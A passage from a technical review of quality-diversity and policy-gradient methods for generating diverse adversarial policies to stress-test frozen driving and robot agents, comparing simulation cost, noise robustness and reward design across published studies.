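MCPG-ME creates some candidates by crossover and the rest by comparing a parent policy with another policy. It works out what the parent would have done in the states the other policy visited. It then adjusts the parent's actions according to how well each policy's choices turned out, and uses the derivatives of the parent's network to convert the adjusted actions into new weights.

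Suppose the adversarial car again has a single weight φ = 0.5 and brakes with force φs, where s is its closing speed. In another car's recorded episode, that car braked with force 3 at s = 2 and then earned an unusually high reward. The first car would have braked with force 1 in the same state. The method would set a target between the two, say 2, and φ should increase because a larger φ means harder braking at any positive closing speed. A full episode provides hundreds of such comparisons without requiring a new simulation or a trained critic.

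The weakness is that the reward after an action depends on everything that happened later. The second car may have caused its crash by swerving five steps after it braked, and the first car won't necessarily swerve. A critic trained on many episodes can average over such differences, but one recorded episode isn't enough to do that. These methods also need a reward at each time step and a policy whose derivatives they can compute, so they don't help with scenarios.

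Mitsides reports that MCPG-ME ran up to nine times faster than critic-based methods, beat DCRL-ME on some tasks, and matched or exceeded every competitor's coverage on all tasks, but his project page gives no tables of scores. The evidence is better for ASCII-ME, a related method that also works without a critic. Cully and colleagues (2025) compared it with MAP-Elites, MEMES, PGA-ME, DCRL-ME and PPGA, both at equal numbers of evaluations and at equal running time. ASCII-ME produced a varied archive of good policies in under 250 seconds on one GPU and was about five times faster than its competitors on average. Its results for a given number of evaluations were competitive, although it lost on the forward-walking ant.

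Critic-based methods have also been found to get worse with larger batches, probably because they train the critic for a fixed number of steps per round. With a million evaluations and 3,000 training steps per round, the critic gets about 11.7 million steps at 256 candidates per round. At 4,096 candidates, there are only 244 rounds, so it gets about 730,000. More training per round would restore the total, but the critic would become the bottleneck again. Methods without a critic avoid this tradeoff, so they are well suited to simulators that run thousands of episodes at once.

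### How simulator speed changes the ranking

The time for a run is roughly

T = E · t / M + A

where E is the number of episodes, t the time per episode, M the number of simulators running in parallel, and A the time for everything else, mainly training networks. In the QDGym trial, MAP-Elites needed 7.4 hours for the ant, nearly all of it presumably simulation, so t was about 2.7 seconds. PGA-ME's extra 12.6 hours are an estimate of A.

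Now suppose each episode takes a minute, as it might in a detailed driving simulator, and the tester can run 100 copies. A million episodes take 167 hours. PGA-ME's critic raises this to 179 hours, about 7% more. At this speed, Fontaine and Nikolaidis's assumption is nearly right, and removing the critic would save little time. Even a small improvement in how much the search learns per episode would justify the extra half day.

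Moving from a graphics processor to slow simulators adds the most time for methods that need many episodes. On a graphics processor, MEMES finished its ant runs in about half the time that PGA-ME needed. On the 100 slow simulators, the almost 33 million episodes of one such MEMES run would take about 230 days, while a million evaluations of PGA-ME would take a week and a half at most. Each of Wan and colleagues' PPGA-based experiments took roughly two days on one graphics processor, but 21 billion time steps would take the slow simulators about 150 days if each ran 1,000 steps a minute.

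Few testers would wait that long, so comparing what each method can do in one day may be more useful. In that time, 100 simulators can run 144,000 one-minute episodes.

| Method | Candidates for the archive in one day |
|---|---|
| MAP-Elites, other plain emitters and PGA-ME | 144,000 |
| CMA-MEGA (ES) and CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | 72,000 |
| PPGA | about 4,000, from 13 rounds |
| MEMES | about 260, from 8 generations |
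| ME-ES at its original settings | 14 |

This table counts candidates, not their quality. In the QDGym trial, the best ant policy from ME-ES scored 2,515 and the best from MAP-Elites scored 1,507, although MAP-Elites had 200 times as many candidates. But 14 candidates cannot fill an archive, however good they are, and 13 rounds of PPGA are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in its published runs.

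For adversarial agents in a slow simulator, PGA-ME and its successor DCRL-ME therefore seem the best choices for limiting simulation time, provided that the simulator returns a useful reward at each step. The difference could be large within a short budget. If a failure search behaved like the hopper runs, PGA-ME would need about 17 hours of simulation to reach the QD score of 1.5 million, and CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) would need nearly three days. When the simulator runs on a graphics processor, the critic is often the slowest part, and MEMES, ASCII-ME and PPGA become much more attractive.

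## Noise, sparse rewards and misleading gradients

PGA-ME and DCRL-ME use estimates to reduce the amount of simulation needed, which helps only if the estimates are good. An estimate can be poor because the simulator is noisy, the critic has had too little training, or the reward gives little information about how to cause a failure.

### How an archive collects lucky scores

The robots in QDGym start each episode with slightly different joint positions, and a bad start can make a robot fall, which ends the episode. The same policy therefore scores differently from run to run. If the search evaluates each candidate only once, a policy that scored well by luck stays in the archive until another scores higher.

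Suppose ten adversarial policies land in the same cell, and each would cause crashes of severity 5 on average. In one run each, they score 4.1, 5.6, 3.8, 5.2, 6.9, 4.7, 5.9, 4.4, 5.1 and 4.3. The archive keeps the fifth policy, which scored 6.9, although it is no better than the others. The search then finds an eleventh policy whose true average is 6. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, this policy has only an 18% chance of beating 6.9, so the search will probably discard the best policy it has found for that cell.

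Searching for longer makes the problem worse. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest score among ten equally good policies is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their true value, and among 100 it is about 2.5 above. Averaging ten episodes per candidate would cut the noise to about a third, and the eleventh policy would then usually score highest, but the search would need ten times as many episodes.

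Noise affects the measures too. A policy that nearly always crashes at medium speed may crash once at high speed and fill a "fast" cell, which inflates coverage.

A lucky crash is still real, and the tester can replay it if the simulator saves its random seed. But it is not reliable evidence that this policy causes such crashes regularly.

### Corrected archives

The usual remedy is to build a corrected archive after the search ends by rerunning every archived policy many times, averaging its objective and measure values, and inserting it into a new archive by the ordinary rules. The loss is the share of the original QD score that is missing from the corrected archive.

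The crash archive in the first example ended with five filled cells and a QD score of 29. Suppose reruns lower the side-on crash from 9 to 7 and the fast head-on crash from 8 to 6. The fast crash from behind averages medium speed and severity 4 over the reruns, so it moves to the medium cell and replaces the severity-3 crash there. The slow head-on crash stays at 4. The corrected QD score is 4 + 7 + 6 + 4 = 21, a loss of 28%, and coverage falls from five cells to four.

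Averaging the measures can misrepresent a policy that behaves in two very different ways. A policy that crashes head-on in half its episodes and from behind in the other half would have an average angle in the side-on range, even though it never crashes side-on. Faldor and colleagues computed the average distance between a policy's cell and the measures it produced in each rerun. This would expose the problem, because the distance would be large for this policy wherever the archive stored it.

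### Which archives hold up

In their study of PGA-ME, Flageat and colleagues reran every archived policy 50 times. Their comparison included two methods designed for noise. MAP-Elites-sampling runs each candidate ten times before deciding whether to store it. Deep-grid keeps up to 50 earlier solutions in each cell and treats them as samples of a single solution.

PGA-ME had the highest corrected QD score on all four robots. MAP-Elites lost a larger share of its score than PGA-ME on every robot except the hopper, where the losses were similar. PGA-ME's best policy lost less than 20% of its score on every robot, and less than 5% on the half-cheetah and the ant. The two methods manage their archives identically and run each candidate once, so the difference probably comes from how they create candidates. TD3 adds noise to actions when it trains the critic, which favours policies that still work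 under small disturbances.

However, the critic in PGA-ME does not take the measures into account. On the half-cheetah and the ant, PGA-ME lost slightly more coverage than QD score, so its behaviours were a little less repeatable than its scores. Deep-grid did poorly, probably because two networks with similar behaviour can have completely different weights, which makes one a poor substitute for the other.

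ME-ES lost the smallest share of its QD score. Flageat and colleagues gave two possible reasons: its gradients average over many perturbed copies, and it runs each candidate 30 times before storing it. In the QDGym trial, ME-ES ran each candidate only once, so the results give some evidence about which reason matters more. The table shows how much the average archived policy's score changed over ten reruns in that trial.

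| Algorithm | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA (ES) | −52 | −106 | −187 | −86 |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | −49 | −81 | −274 | −97 |
| PGA-ME | −4 | −92 | −435 | −74 |
| MAP-Elites | −109 | −339 | −509 | −186 |
| ME-ES | +78 | −645 | −631 | +2 |

Without the 30 runs, ME-ES had the largest drops of any method on the half-cheetah and the hopper. Its gradients were also cruder in this trial, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated runs, but they probably did much to limit the drops.

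MAP-Elites produced significantly less robust policies than both CMA-MEGA versions on all four robots. Its best hopper policy had a recorded score of 2,648, but on video the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell over.

In a stricter test, Faldor and colleagues reran each policy 512 times. DCRL-ME's expected QD score was at least as high as any competitor's on all seven tasks. Its policies also stayed closer to their cells than those of every earlier method except ME-ES. A method can look very reliable if it only reaches the easy behaviours, and Faldor and colleagues point out that ME-ES had an easier job because it filled fewer cells.

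PPGA averages ten episodes before it stores a branch, but luck still affected the scores. After 50 reruns per policy, PPGA still had the best single policy on all four robots, but it lost its lead in QD score on the half-cheetah and the walker. Only on those two robots did PPGA reset the randomness of its actions in each round. This may have made its policies less repeatable, though the study did not test it.

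Noise can occasionally help a search. Flageat and colleagues found that the methods they compared reached lower QD scores when the ant robot always started in the same position. They suggest that random starts helped the search explore.

### When PGA-ME's gradients are useful

PGA-ME's gradients matter mainly early in a run, based on counts of which candidates entered the archive. Crossover and the gradient contributed about equally at first, but later the gradient candidates added almost nothing while crossover kept producing improvements. The early phase was shortest on the hopper and longest on the ant.

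Versions that generated 25%, 50% or 75% of candidates with gradients performed about equally well overall, but versions that used only crossover or only gradients were clearly worse. The gradient-only version's results also varied a lot between runs.

I would be cautious about switching the critic off halfway through, because the counts come from single episodes. A slightly altered copy of a good policy can enter the archive through a lucky run, so some of crossover's late successes may not be improvements. The gradient may also have become less effective because the critic was not good enough to improve policies that were already decent.

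### Critics with too little training

*Understanding the Synergies between Quality-Diversity and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2023) provides direct evidence for that last possibility. It compares PGA-ME's training with ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes roughly one gradient step per simulated time step. A PGA-ME round with 128 candidates can produce 128,000 time steps, but the original settings train the critic for only 300 gradient steps per round.

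If each training step uses 256 recorded transitions, the critic draws 76,800 per round, so it uses each recorded transition less than once on average. This weakens one of the main arguments for critics, that they can reuse the same experience many times.

Lim and colleagues raised the number of critic steps per round from 300 to as many as 100,000, using TD3 on the half-cheetah and SAC (soft actor-critic), a related method that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions random, on the humanoid. More training improved the archives without any extra evaluations, and the best settings used at least ten times as many steps as earlier work. Going from 300 to 5,000 steps on the half-cheetah raised the number of gradient candidates entering the archive per round from 0.24 to 0.38, and going from 300 to 50,000 on the humanoid raised it from 0.76 to 2.38.

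Lim and colleagues stopped every run after 21 hours, and the extra training took so long that the versions with the most of it had not finished their evaluations by then. The later DCRL-ME experiments used 3,000 training steps for 256 candidates, about five times as many per candidate as the original PGA-ME settings, so even the original PGA-ME critics may have been undertrained.

With enough training, the SAC version of PGA-ME learned to control the humanoid. TD3 failed on the humanoid even in ordinary reinforcement learning, with no archive. SAC and TD3 both learn from old data, so the failure of TD3GA, the version of PPGA that used TD3, is weak evidence against off-policy learning in general. However, SAC did worse than TD3 on the ant, and Lim and colleagues left open whether SAC's random policies repeat their behaviour reliably.

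Longer training could make a critic overfit, so Lim and colleagues tried two standard safeguards, dropout and layer normalisation, but performance fell on all three robots they tested. They attribute this to the data already coming from many different policies, which makes overfitting less likely. Computing time still limits longer training. They estimated that training the critic another 20 times as much would take almost 900 hours on a graphics processor for a million evaluations, and a shortened attempt brought little improvement.

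### Before the first failure

More training doesn't help a critic if its training data contains no failures. Suppose the objective is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and policies near the current one cause a crash in one episode out of 10,000. A batch of 100 perturbed copies has about a 1% chance of containing any crash. In the other 99% of batches, every copy scores 0 and the evolution-strategy formula gives a gradient of zero.

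On a flat objective, CMA-MEGA (ES) produces a full-length gradient in an arbitrary direction, which can be worse than no information. This happens because it ranks copies by their position in a sorted list, so tied copies still get different ranks, and then scales the gradient to length 1.

A critic has the same problem. If every recorded reward is 0, the correct prediction is 0 for every action, so no action looks better than another. Any slope in the critic's predictions is left over from its random starting weights.

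The critic may not learn even from the first crash. At the settings Flageat and colleagues used, a round can add 100,000 transitions to a buffer of one million, so a crash stays there for about ten rounds. The critic samples 76,800 transitions per round, so it samples the crash 0.77 times on average before the buffer discards it, and there is a 46% chance that it never does. Ten times as much training would reduce that chance to below 0.1%. A tester could also store failures in a separate buffer and include some in every batch.

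Searching for diversity can help find the first failure, because an archive can keep spreading to new cells while the objective is flat. This only works if the measures are defined in episodes without a failure. Impact speed is undefined when two cars don't collide, so a search could instead use the speed at the moment when they are closest. Diversity does not guarantee success, and both CMA-ME and DCRL-ME scored zero on the two sparse maze tasks in the BFM-QD study.

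### Rewards that lead into a dead end

A deceptive reward gives plenty of signal, but following it leads away from the solution. In the mazes that Pierrot and colleagues used to test QD-PG, an agent can be close to the exit but on the wrong side of a wall. To get out, it has to move away from the exit and receive lower rewards for a while.

More accurate gradients don't solve this, because they follow the same reward. Ordinary TD3 scored −129 in the point maze, about the same as PGA-ME and far worse than QD-PG. QD-PG and ME-ES solved the ant maze, which required getting within a distance of 10 from the goal. None of the eight reinforcement learning methods in the main comparison did, though several were designed for exploration.

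How the critics are trained may explain part of the difference. PGA-ME trains its critic with a greedy actor, and if that actor gets stuck in the dead end, the critic's predictions can mislead every other policy. QD-PG trains its critics with all the policies. Pierrot and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable, so they avoided large archives and typically used about a third as many cells as PGA-ME. Learning in the ant maze also sometimes had difficulty starting.

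Faldor and colleagues adapted the ant trap to test DCG-ME and DCRL-ME. They kept the walls, but the ant has to reach every point on the plane while using little energy. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together in the archive but need very different routes, so the critic has to learn an abrupt change between neighbouring targets. DCG-ME had a significantly higher QD score than MAP-Elites, ME-ES, PGA-ME and QD-PG, and DCRL-ME scored higher still.

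However, Faldor and colleagues had removed the original trap's reward for running forward, so nothing drew the ant into the dead end any more. The result is good evidence that a critic with target measures can handle sharp boundaries, but much weaker evidence about whether that critic would escape a misleading reward.

### Rewards that suit one method and mislead another

Whether a reward is misleading can also depend on the method. In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) trained simulated robots with OpenAI-ES and PPO, using rewards designed for reinforcement learning. Most of the robots were rewarded for speed towards a target, earned 1 point per step for staying upright, and lost points for using energy.

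OpenAI-ES got higher rewards than PPO on four of the five robots, but its robots walked much worse. In most runs on those four, the robot found a stable posture and stood still. A robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points from the upright bonus alone, and standing still avoids most of the penalties.

Pagliuca and colleagues then designed rewards for OpenAI-ES. Rewarding speed alone was enough for the hopper and the walker. The half-cheetah also needed a penalty for pushing joints to their limits, and the ant needed a bonus of just 0.01 for staying upright. With these rewards, OpenAI-ES produced good walking in most runs, while PPO did much worse than before on every robot except the humanoid.

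Their explanation is that PPO explores with random actions, which make it hard to stand still and easy to fall. PPO therefore benefits from a large bonus for staying upright. OpenAI-ES perturbs the weights and adds very little noise to the actions, so it can hold a pose and collect the bonus. This is a hypothesis, but even if it is wrong, a comparison that uses a reward designed for one method can be unfair to the other, as may have happened in the QDGym trial.

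Accurate gradient estimates were still needed even with a better reward. On the humanoid, OpenAI-ES scored below 200 on average with populations of 40, 100 or 200, but 1,867 with a population of 500, using the same total amount of simulation.

### Graded objectives for failures

A tester can avoid a flat objective by scoring how close the tested agent came to failing. For a driving program, the objective could be minus the smallest gap between the two cars. If 100 perturbed copies all miss, but some miss by 3 metres and others by 5, an evolution strategy can use those differences to estimate a gradient.

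This objective could mislead a search, just as distance to the exit does in a maze. Suppose one adversarial car drives steadily in the next lane, 1 metre from the tested agent, and causes it no difficulty. Another cuts in and brakes, and the tested agent stops 4 metres behind it. The first car scores better, but the second may only need to brake slightly later to cause a crash. The search would have to accept larger gaps to get from the first policy to the second.

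Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, handles this case better. The first car isn't closing in, so its time to collision is infinite. If the second car is 6 metres ahead and the gap is shrinking at 12 metres per second, its time to collision is half a second. But this score can also mislead the search, for example by favouring fast approaches that the tested agent always handles by braking.

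Critics and PPO need a reward at every step, which can also mislead the search. Suppose the adversarial car earns 1 point for each step within 5 metres of the tested agent and 100 points for a crash, which ends the episode. Following closely for all 300 steps earns 300 points, while a crash at step 100 earns at most 200. The search would learn to tailgate instead of crash, much as OpenAI-ES learned to stand still.

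One fix is to reward each reduction in the gap and penalise each increase. The total reward is then the starting gap minus the final gap, however long the episode lasts. A car that starts 20 metres away and follows at 2 metres gets 18, and one that crashes gets 20 plus the 100 for the crash. But DCG-ME and DCRL-ME need non-negative rewards, and adding a constant to every step would again reward the car for making the episode last longer. The tester would have to make all episodes the same length, for example by continuing to add the constant after a crash.

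Another option is to make the smallest gap a measure and keep crash severity as the objective. Policies that leave a wide gap then have their own cells, so policies that come closer can't replace them. The archive may also remain useful if the objective turns out to be a poor choice. Pierrot and colleagues moved the goal in the ant maze to 100 random places and, for each one, tried only 20 policies from an existing archive. On average, the best of the 20 came within about 10 units of the new goal without further training.

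## Generating adversarial agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from robots that learn to walk without an opponent. An adversarial agent also has to deal with the tested agent, but that agent never changes during the search, so it counts as part of the environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, put this formally. If the adversary takes action a and the tested agent takes action b from its fixed policy π, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

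T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

The search only needs to run the tested agent, so its weights can stay secret. Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the agent is frozen, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

The parts of a quality-diversity search then have direct counterparts.

| Quality-diversity search | Search for adversarial agents |
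|---|---|
| Simulator | The game, with the frozen tested agent inside it |
| Solution | The weights of an adversarial policy |
| Objective | The tested agent's loss |
| Measures | How the adversary makes the tested agent fail |
| Archive | A collection of different ways to beat the tested agent |

### Why policy gradients fit this problem

Policy gradients suit adversarial policies, which usually have thousands of weights and act at every time step. A suitable reward often exists already, because if developers trained the tested agent by reinforcement learning, they wrote a reward for it, and the tester can reverse its sign. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) reversed a robot's reward to train adversaries that disturb its movements, so an adversary lost 2 points for any step in which the robot earned 2.

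Many games give a reward only for winning or losing, so a critic has little to learn from until the adversary starts to win. How the adversary wins is also often clear only at the end of the game, which is a problem for PPGA, which uses measure signals at each step.

### Single adversaries trained with PPO

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries for four games between simulated robots. The tested agents had practised against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of that.

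In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86%, although it only fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions. To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversary in 99% of games, while a normal blocker's win rate rose to 78%. The adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw, without physically blocking it.

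The method was less reliable in a sumo game, where the first player to fall loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One tested agent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other agents, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did.

These adversaries received a reward only at the end of each game, so a policy gradient can sometimes learn from a win-or-lose reward. In a penalty shootout, an opponent that moved at random or not at all won 30% to 50% of games against some tested agents, which gave PPO wins to learn from immediately. In the blocking game, such opponents won less than 1% of the time, but PPO still succeeded. Even a win rate of one in 200 would provide 50 wins in 10,000 games. It would be much harder for PPO to learn to beat a tested agent that fails once in a million games.

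The results also make memory in the tested agents less of a concern than it seemed earlier. The agents in the shootout and sumo games had networks with memory that the adversary could not observe, but PPO still trained adversaries that beat several of them. A critic might work less well against such agents, since it also learns from old episodes of other policies.

Later work extended the attack to much stronger agents. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), which introduced MADRID, a search method applied to football, cites adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against the leading Go program KataGo.

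### Why one adversary is not enough

Gleave and colleagues also retrained a tested agent against its adversary. This protected the agent from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the agent. The search found this second weakness only after retraining had removed the first.

Retraining can also do harm. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining on one combat map raised the tested agents' performance under attack from 0 to 0.8, but lowered their performance without an attack from 0.95 to 0.35. A developer would therefore want to know the range of failures before deciding which are worth fixing.

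Training 1,000 adversaries with separate PPO runs would take 20 billion time steps, at 20 million per run. In the QDGym trial, PGA-ME filled archives of about 1,000 solutions with at most 1 billion steps, though on a different kind of task. Separate runs may also keep finding the same weakness. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting weights and noisy gradients to make their adversaries differ, and expected them all to turn out the same if the agent had only one way to fail. Their agent was also learning, so when it adapted to one adversary, the others could gain by attacking it differently. This pressure to differ is absent when the agent is frozen.

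### AED: one reward for each type of accident

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AED*, get diversity by deciding in advance which failures to look for. They tested driving programs on a simulated highway and a roundabout, with two or three adversarial cars, and looked for three types of accident: collisions during a left lane change, collisions during a right lane change, and rear-end collisions. AED trains a separate set of adversaries for each type:

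1. A language model describes the accident type and writes six possible reward functions for it, including rules for deciding whether the tested program was at fault.
2. AED trains adversaries with each reward. A person compares the results, partly by watching videos, and picks the best reward.
3. AED sorts the recorded accidents into the intended type and all others. It trains a second reward model to prefer the intended type, then trains the adversaries again with both rewards.

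Each adversarial policy trained for 10 million time steps with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. The table shows how often the adversaries caused the intended accident with the tested program at fault. Each range covers three driving programs and both numbers of adversarial cars. VDARS is an earlier method that uses a single handwritten reward.

| Road and accident type | AED | VDARS |
|---|---|---|
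| Highway, left lane change | 89–100% | 26–80% |
| Highway, right lane change | 12–100% | 0–40% |
| Highway, rear-end | 31–96% | 0–2% |
| Roundabout, left lane change | 0–9% | 0–3% |
| Roundabout, right lane change | 4–24% | 0–17% |
| Roundabout, rear-end | 3–22% | 0–14% |

AED worked very well on the highway and much less well on the roundabout, where VDARS had the higher rate in 4 of the 18 comparisons. The comparison also favours AED because its adversaries targeted one accident type at a time, while VDARS was not specifically set up to cause rear-end collisions.

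In effect, AED fills an archive with three cells, and each cell needs its own reward and training runs. This approach is reasonable for a few accident types that an engineer can name, but it would be impractical for a grid of ten impact speeds by ten angles. It also can't reveal a type of failure that nobody thought to list.

### Rational Policy Gradient: ruling out sabotage

Any failure search can find failures that no agent could have prevented, such as a crash caused by a car ramming the tested agent at full speed. AED's rules about fault address this problem. Gleave and colleagues avoided it by choosing zero-sum games, and noted that in driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable.

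Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, studied the problem in cooperative games, where an adversary can always make the team fail by refusing to help. They require the adversary to be rational, meaning its behaviour must be the best response to some possible partner. To enforce this, they train the adversary only to score as well as possible with a helper called a manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave so that the adversary picks up habits that work badly with the tested agent. The manipulator's gradient passes through the adversary's learning step, so it accounts for how changes in the manipulator's behaviour affect what the adversary learns.

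In the cooking game Overcooked, a tested agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an adversary trained this way. The tested agent played as if both cooks would move clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary moved anticlockwise. This is a real weakness, since a sensible partner might also move anticlockwise.

The method can also produce diverse policies without an archive or chosen measures. It trains two policies to score well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, which should push them towards incompatible strategies. In one Overcooked kitchen, an earlier method with the same aim scored 240 for matched pairs and 1.25 for mixed pairs. The mixed pairs scored badly only because the agents had learned to stand in front of the plates when they met an unfamiliar partner. With the rationality requirement, mixed pairs also scored 240. Lauffer and colleagues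 concluded that this kitchen allows very little real diversity. In a coin-collecting game that did allow it, the two policies learned to collect different colours.

The same problem could occur on a larger scale in a quality-diversity archive. If the objective rewards every crash, the archive may fill hundreds of cells with different ways of ramming the tested agent. Neither PGA-ME nor a plain emitter prevents this, so the tester has to write an objective that accounts for which agent is at fault. The manipulator is one alternative, but its gradients take a lot of computation, and Lauffer and colleagues trained only two policies at a time for diversity.

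### GAME: evolving both sides

*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAME, which evolves both sides of a contest using archives but no gradients. It starts with random solutions for one side and keeps a small archive of opponents for each solution. After a fixed number of evaluations, it selects a varied set of the best opponents, freezes them and evolves the other side against them. New candidates come from mutation, and in one game also from crossover.

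GAME can use an image-recognition network instead of hand-designed measures. The network turns frames from a video of each contest into a list of 2,560 numbers, so contests that look different count as different behaviours. Using this many measures would be impractical for PPGA, which would have to train 2,561 copies of its policy, one for each measure and one for the objective.

Anne and colleagues tested GAME in three domains:

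| Domain | What evolves | Budget per run |
|---|---|---|
| Battle game | Decision rules for an army | 2 million battles |
| Wrestling | Bodies of soft robots | 200,000 matches |
| Card game | Decks of 30 cards | 80,000 evaluations of 50 games each |

Only the battle game evolved policies, and these were trees of rules instead of neural networks. In one of its three main runs, an arms race developed between the two sides. The share of red armies with a rule for attacking the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40%, and the share of blue armies that healed their archers rose from 1% to 30%.

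In the other two domains, Anne and colleagues compared GAME with a search that evolved one side against fixed opponents. GAME's best wrestlers were stronger in a tournament, and so were its decks in 7 of 10 comparisons. But the one-sided search had higher coverage in wrestling (42.5% versus 38.8%) and roughly twice the coverage in the card game. The one-sided search's best deck also did better against the fixed starting deck in 7 of 10 cases, usually by a small margin.

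One-sided search is the better choice for testing a frozen agent, because its purpose is to adapt closely to that agent, even though Anne and colleagues treat adapting too closely to a fixed opponent as a flaw. GAME becomes useful if the developer also plans to retrain the agent, because the next version will face a new set of adversaries.

### Choosing opponents by tournament

In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) used GAME's successor to evolve neural networks for Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase between two pursuers and two evaders. They ran each version 20 times per game with 1.5 million evaluations. Mutation added Gaussian noise to 30% of a network's weights.

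The new version of GAME mainly changes how it chooses opponents for the next generation. The original chose opponents that looked different, which turned out to be no better than choosing at random. The new version makes every candidate play against the same 50 opponents and compares the resulting rankings. Suppose two cats both do best against mouse A, then B, then C, while a third does best against C, then B, then A. The first two pose much the same challenge, even if they move differently, and the third poses a new one.

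With this rule, the best cat beat 57% of the mice in the final tournament, up from 42%, and the best pursuers won 48% of contests, up from 38%. The mice and evaders, which already won about 90% of the time, improved only slightly. The new rule also produced better collections. For every mouse in the tournament, a typical set of 50 cats contained at least one that caught it, which wasn't true with the original rule.

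The sets contained less variety than their size suggests. Three well-chosen opponents were typically enough to beat each of the 50 solutions in a set at least once. An archive of adversaries could have the same problem if the adversaries in many cells exploit the same weakness in ways that only look different. A tester with several versions of an agent could check this by comparing which versions each adversary beats.

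### What carries over from walking robots

No published study appears to have used PGA-ME, DCG-ME or PPGA to build adversaries against a fixed agent under test. In both papers, Anne and colleagues review earlier adversarial uses of quality-diversity search and mention no such study. The closest precedent used plain emitters. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues used CMA-ME to evolve networks that played Hearthstone against six fixed decks. The case for gradients in this setting therefore rests on results from walking robots.

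Some of those results should carry over, because with the tested agent frozen, the adversary's problem has the same mathematical form as the walking tasks, and a critic can again reuse recorded steps. A single critic should also still tend to pull every policy towards the same behaviour, and this may be worse if one weakness is much easier to exploit than the rest. Noise will matter at least as much, because the tested agent may act at random.

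Faldor and colleagues measured DCG-ME's advantage over PGA-ME only on locomotion tasks, and the size of that advantage is unlikely to carry over to adversarial agents. Some cells may also be much harder to reach for an adversary than for a walking robot, in which case PPGA's measure gradients could help more than they did in the walking tests.

The usual bonus for staying upright could be harmful, since the adversary beat the runner by lying on the ground. Its success also suggests that the objective may be less smooth than walking speed, since a small change in posture could determine whether the tested agent falls over.

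The evidence for plain mutation is also limited, because the networks in the cat-and-mouse game were small. Their hidden layers had 32 and 16 neurons, with 512 weights connecting the two layers. For PPGA, Batra and colleagues used two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, connected by 16,384 weights. Mutation that works for a simple chase may fail for an adversary controlling a humanoid body.

Walking results also understate the effort of tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that the best settings for a learned adversary differ from one tested agent to another, so trying only a few can make an agent look more robust than it is. Similarly, Lauffer and colleagues found that an agent that scored 0.98 in training scored 0.96 against one type of rational adversary but only 0.16 against another. A tester may have to repeat the tuning for each new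 version of the agent, which favours plain emitters because they have far fewer settings than PGA-ME.

### An illustration: a football defender

The following example is invented, except for the algorithm settings. The tested agent is a football attacker that starts with the ball 40 metres from goal. The adversary is a defender controlled by a network with 20,000 weights. Each episode lasts up to 300 time steps.

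The objective is the ball's distance from goal at the end of the episode, or 0 if the attacker scores. This can be split into steps by giving the defender 1 point for each metre the ball moves away from goal and subtracting 1 for each metre it moves closer. The measures are the share of time the defender spends within 2 metres of the attacker and the ball's final position across the width of the pitch. Each measure has ten ranges, so the archive has 100 cells.

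Suppose the archive is partly full and each method runs one generation of 256 candidates. PGA-ME uses the settings from the DCRL-ME experiments.

| | PGA-ME | Plain emitter |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 128 crossover, 127 gradient, 1 greedy actor | 256 samples |
| Time steps, at most | 76,800 | 76,800 |
| Critic training steps | 3,000 | 0 |
| Gradient steps on candidates | 19,050 | 0 |
| New cells filled (invented) | 5, averaging 12 metres | 12, averaging 10 metres |
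| Cells improved (invented) | 24, by 5 metres on average | 10, by 3 metres on average |
| Gain in QD score | 60 + 120 = 180 | 120 + 30 = 150 |

With the same amount of simulation, PGA-ME improves known defensive behaviors more, while the plain emitter finds more new ones.

The critic adds 22,050 training steps per generation, which would take about two minutes at the average speed of the QDGym ant runs. In that time, 100 simulators could run about 200 more one-minute episodes, so the plain emitter could test nearly twice as many candidates in the same total time. The overhead is much larger than in the earlier estimate for slow simulators because these settings use about 11 times as many training steps per candidate. A newer graphics processor would reduce it.

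PGA-ME's lead also depends on the gradient candidates landing in cells where they improve the archive. Suppose they made 18 of the 24 improvements. If close marking in the centre of the pitch works best, the critic may push every defender towards it, including those that stay back or force the attacker wide. The gradient candidates would then land in cells that already hold better defenders. Without their 18 improvements, PGA-ME's gain would fall from 180 to 90, well below the plain emitter's 150. DCG-ME could avoid this by giving the critic target measures, but the tester would first have to remove the negative rewards.

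Suppose the defender earns 1 point for preventing a goal and nothing otherwise, and the attacker has scored in every episode so far. The critic has learned nothing, so the 127 gradient candidates use up to 38,100 time steps on arbitrary changes. A plain emitter with a soft archive can still spread across the two measures if the tester sets the minimum objective below 0, so that new cells count as improvements. It would make sense to begin with plain candidates and add the critic once defenders have stopped enough attacks for it to learn from.

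## Generating adversarial scenarios

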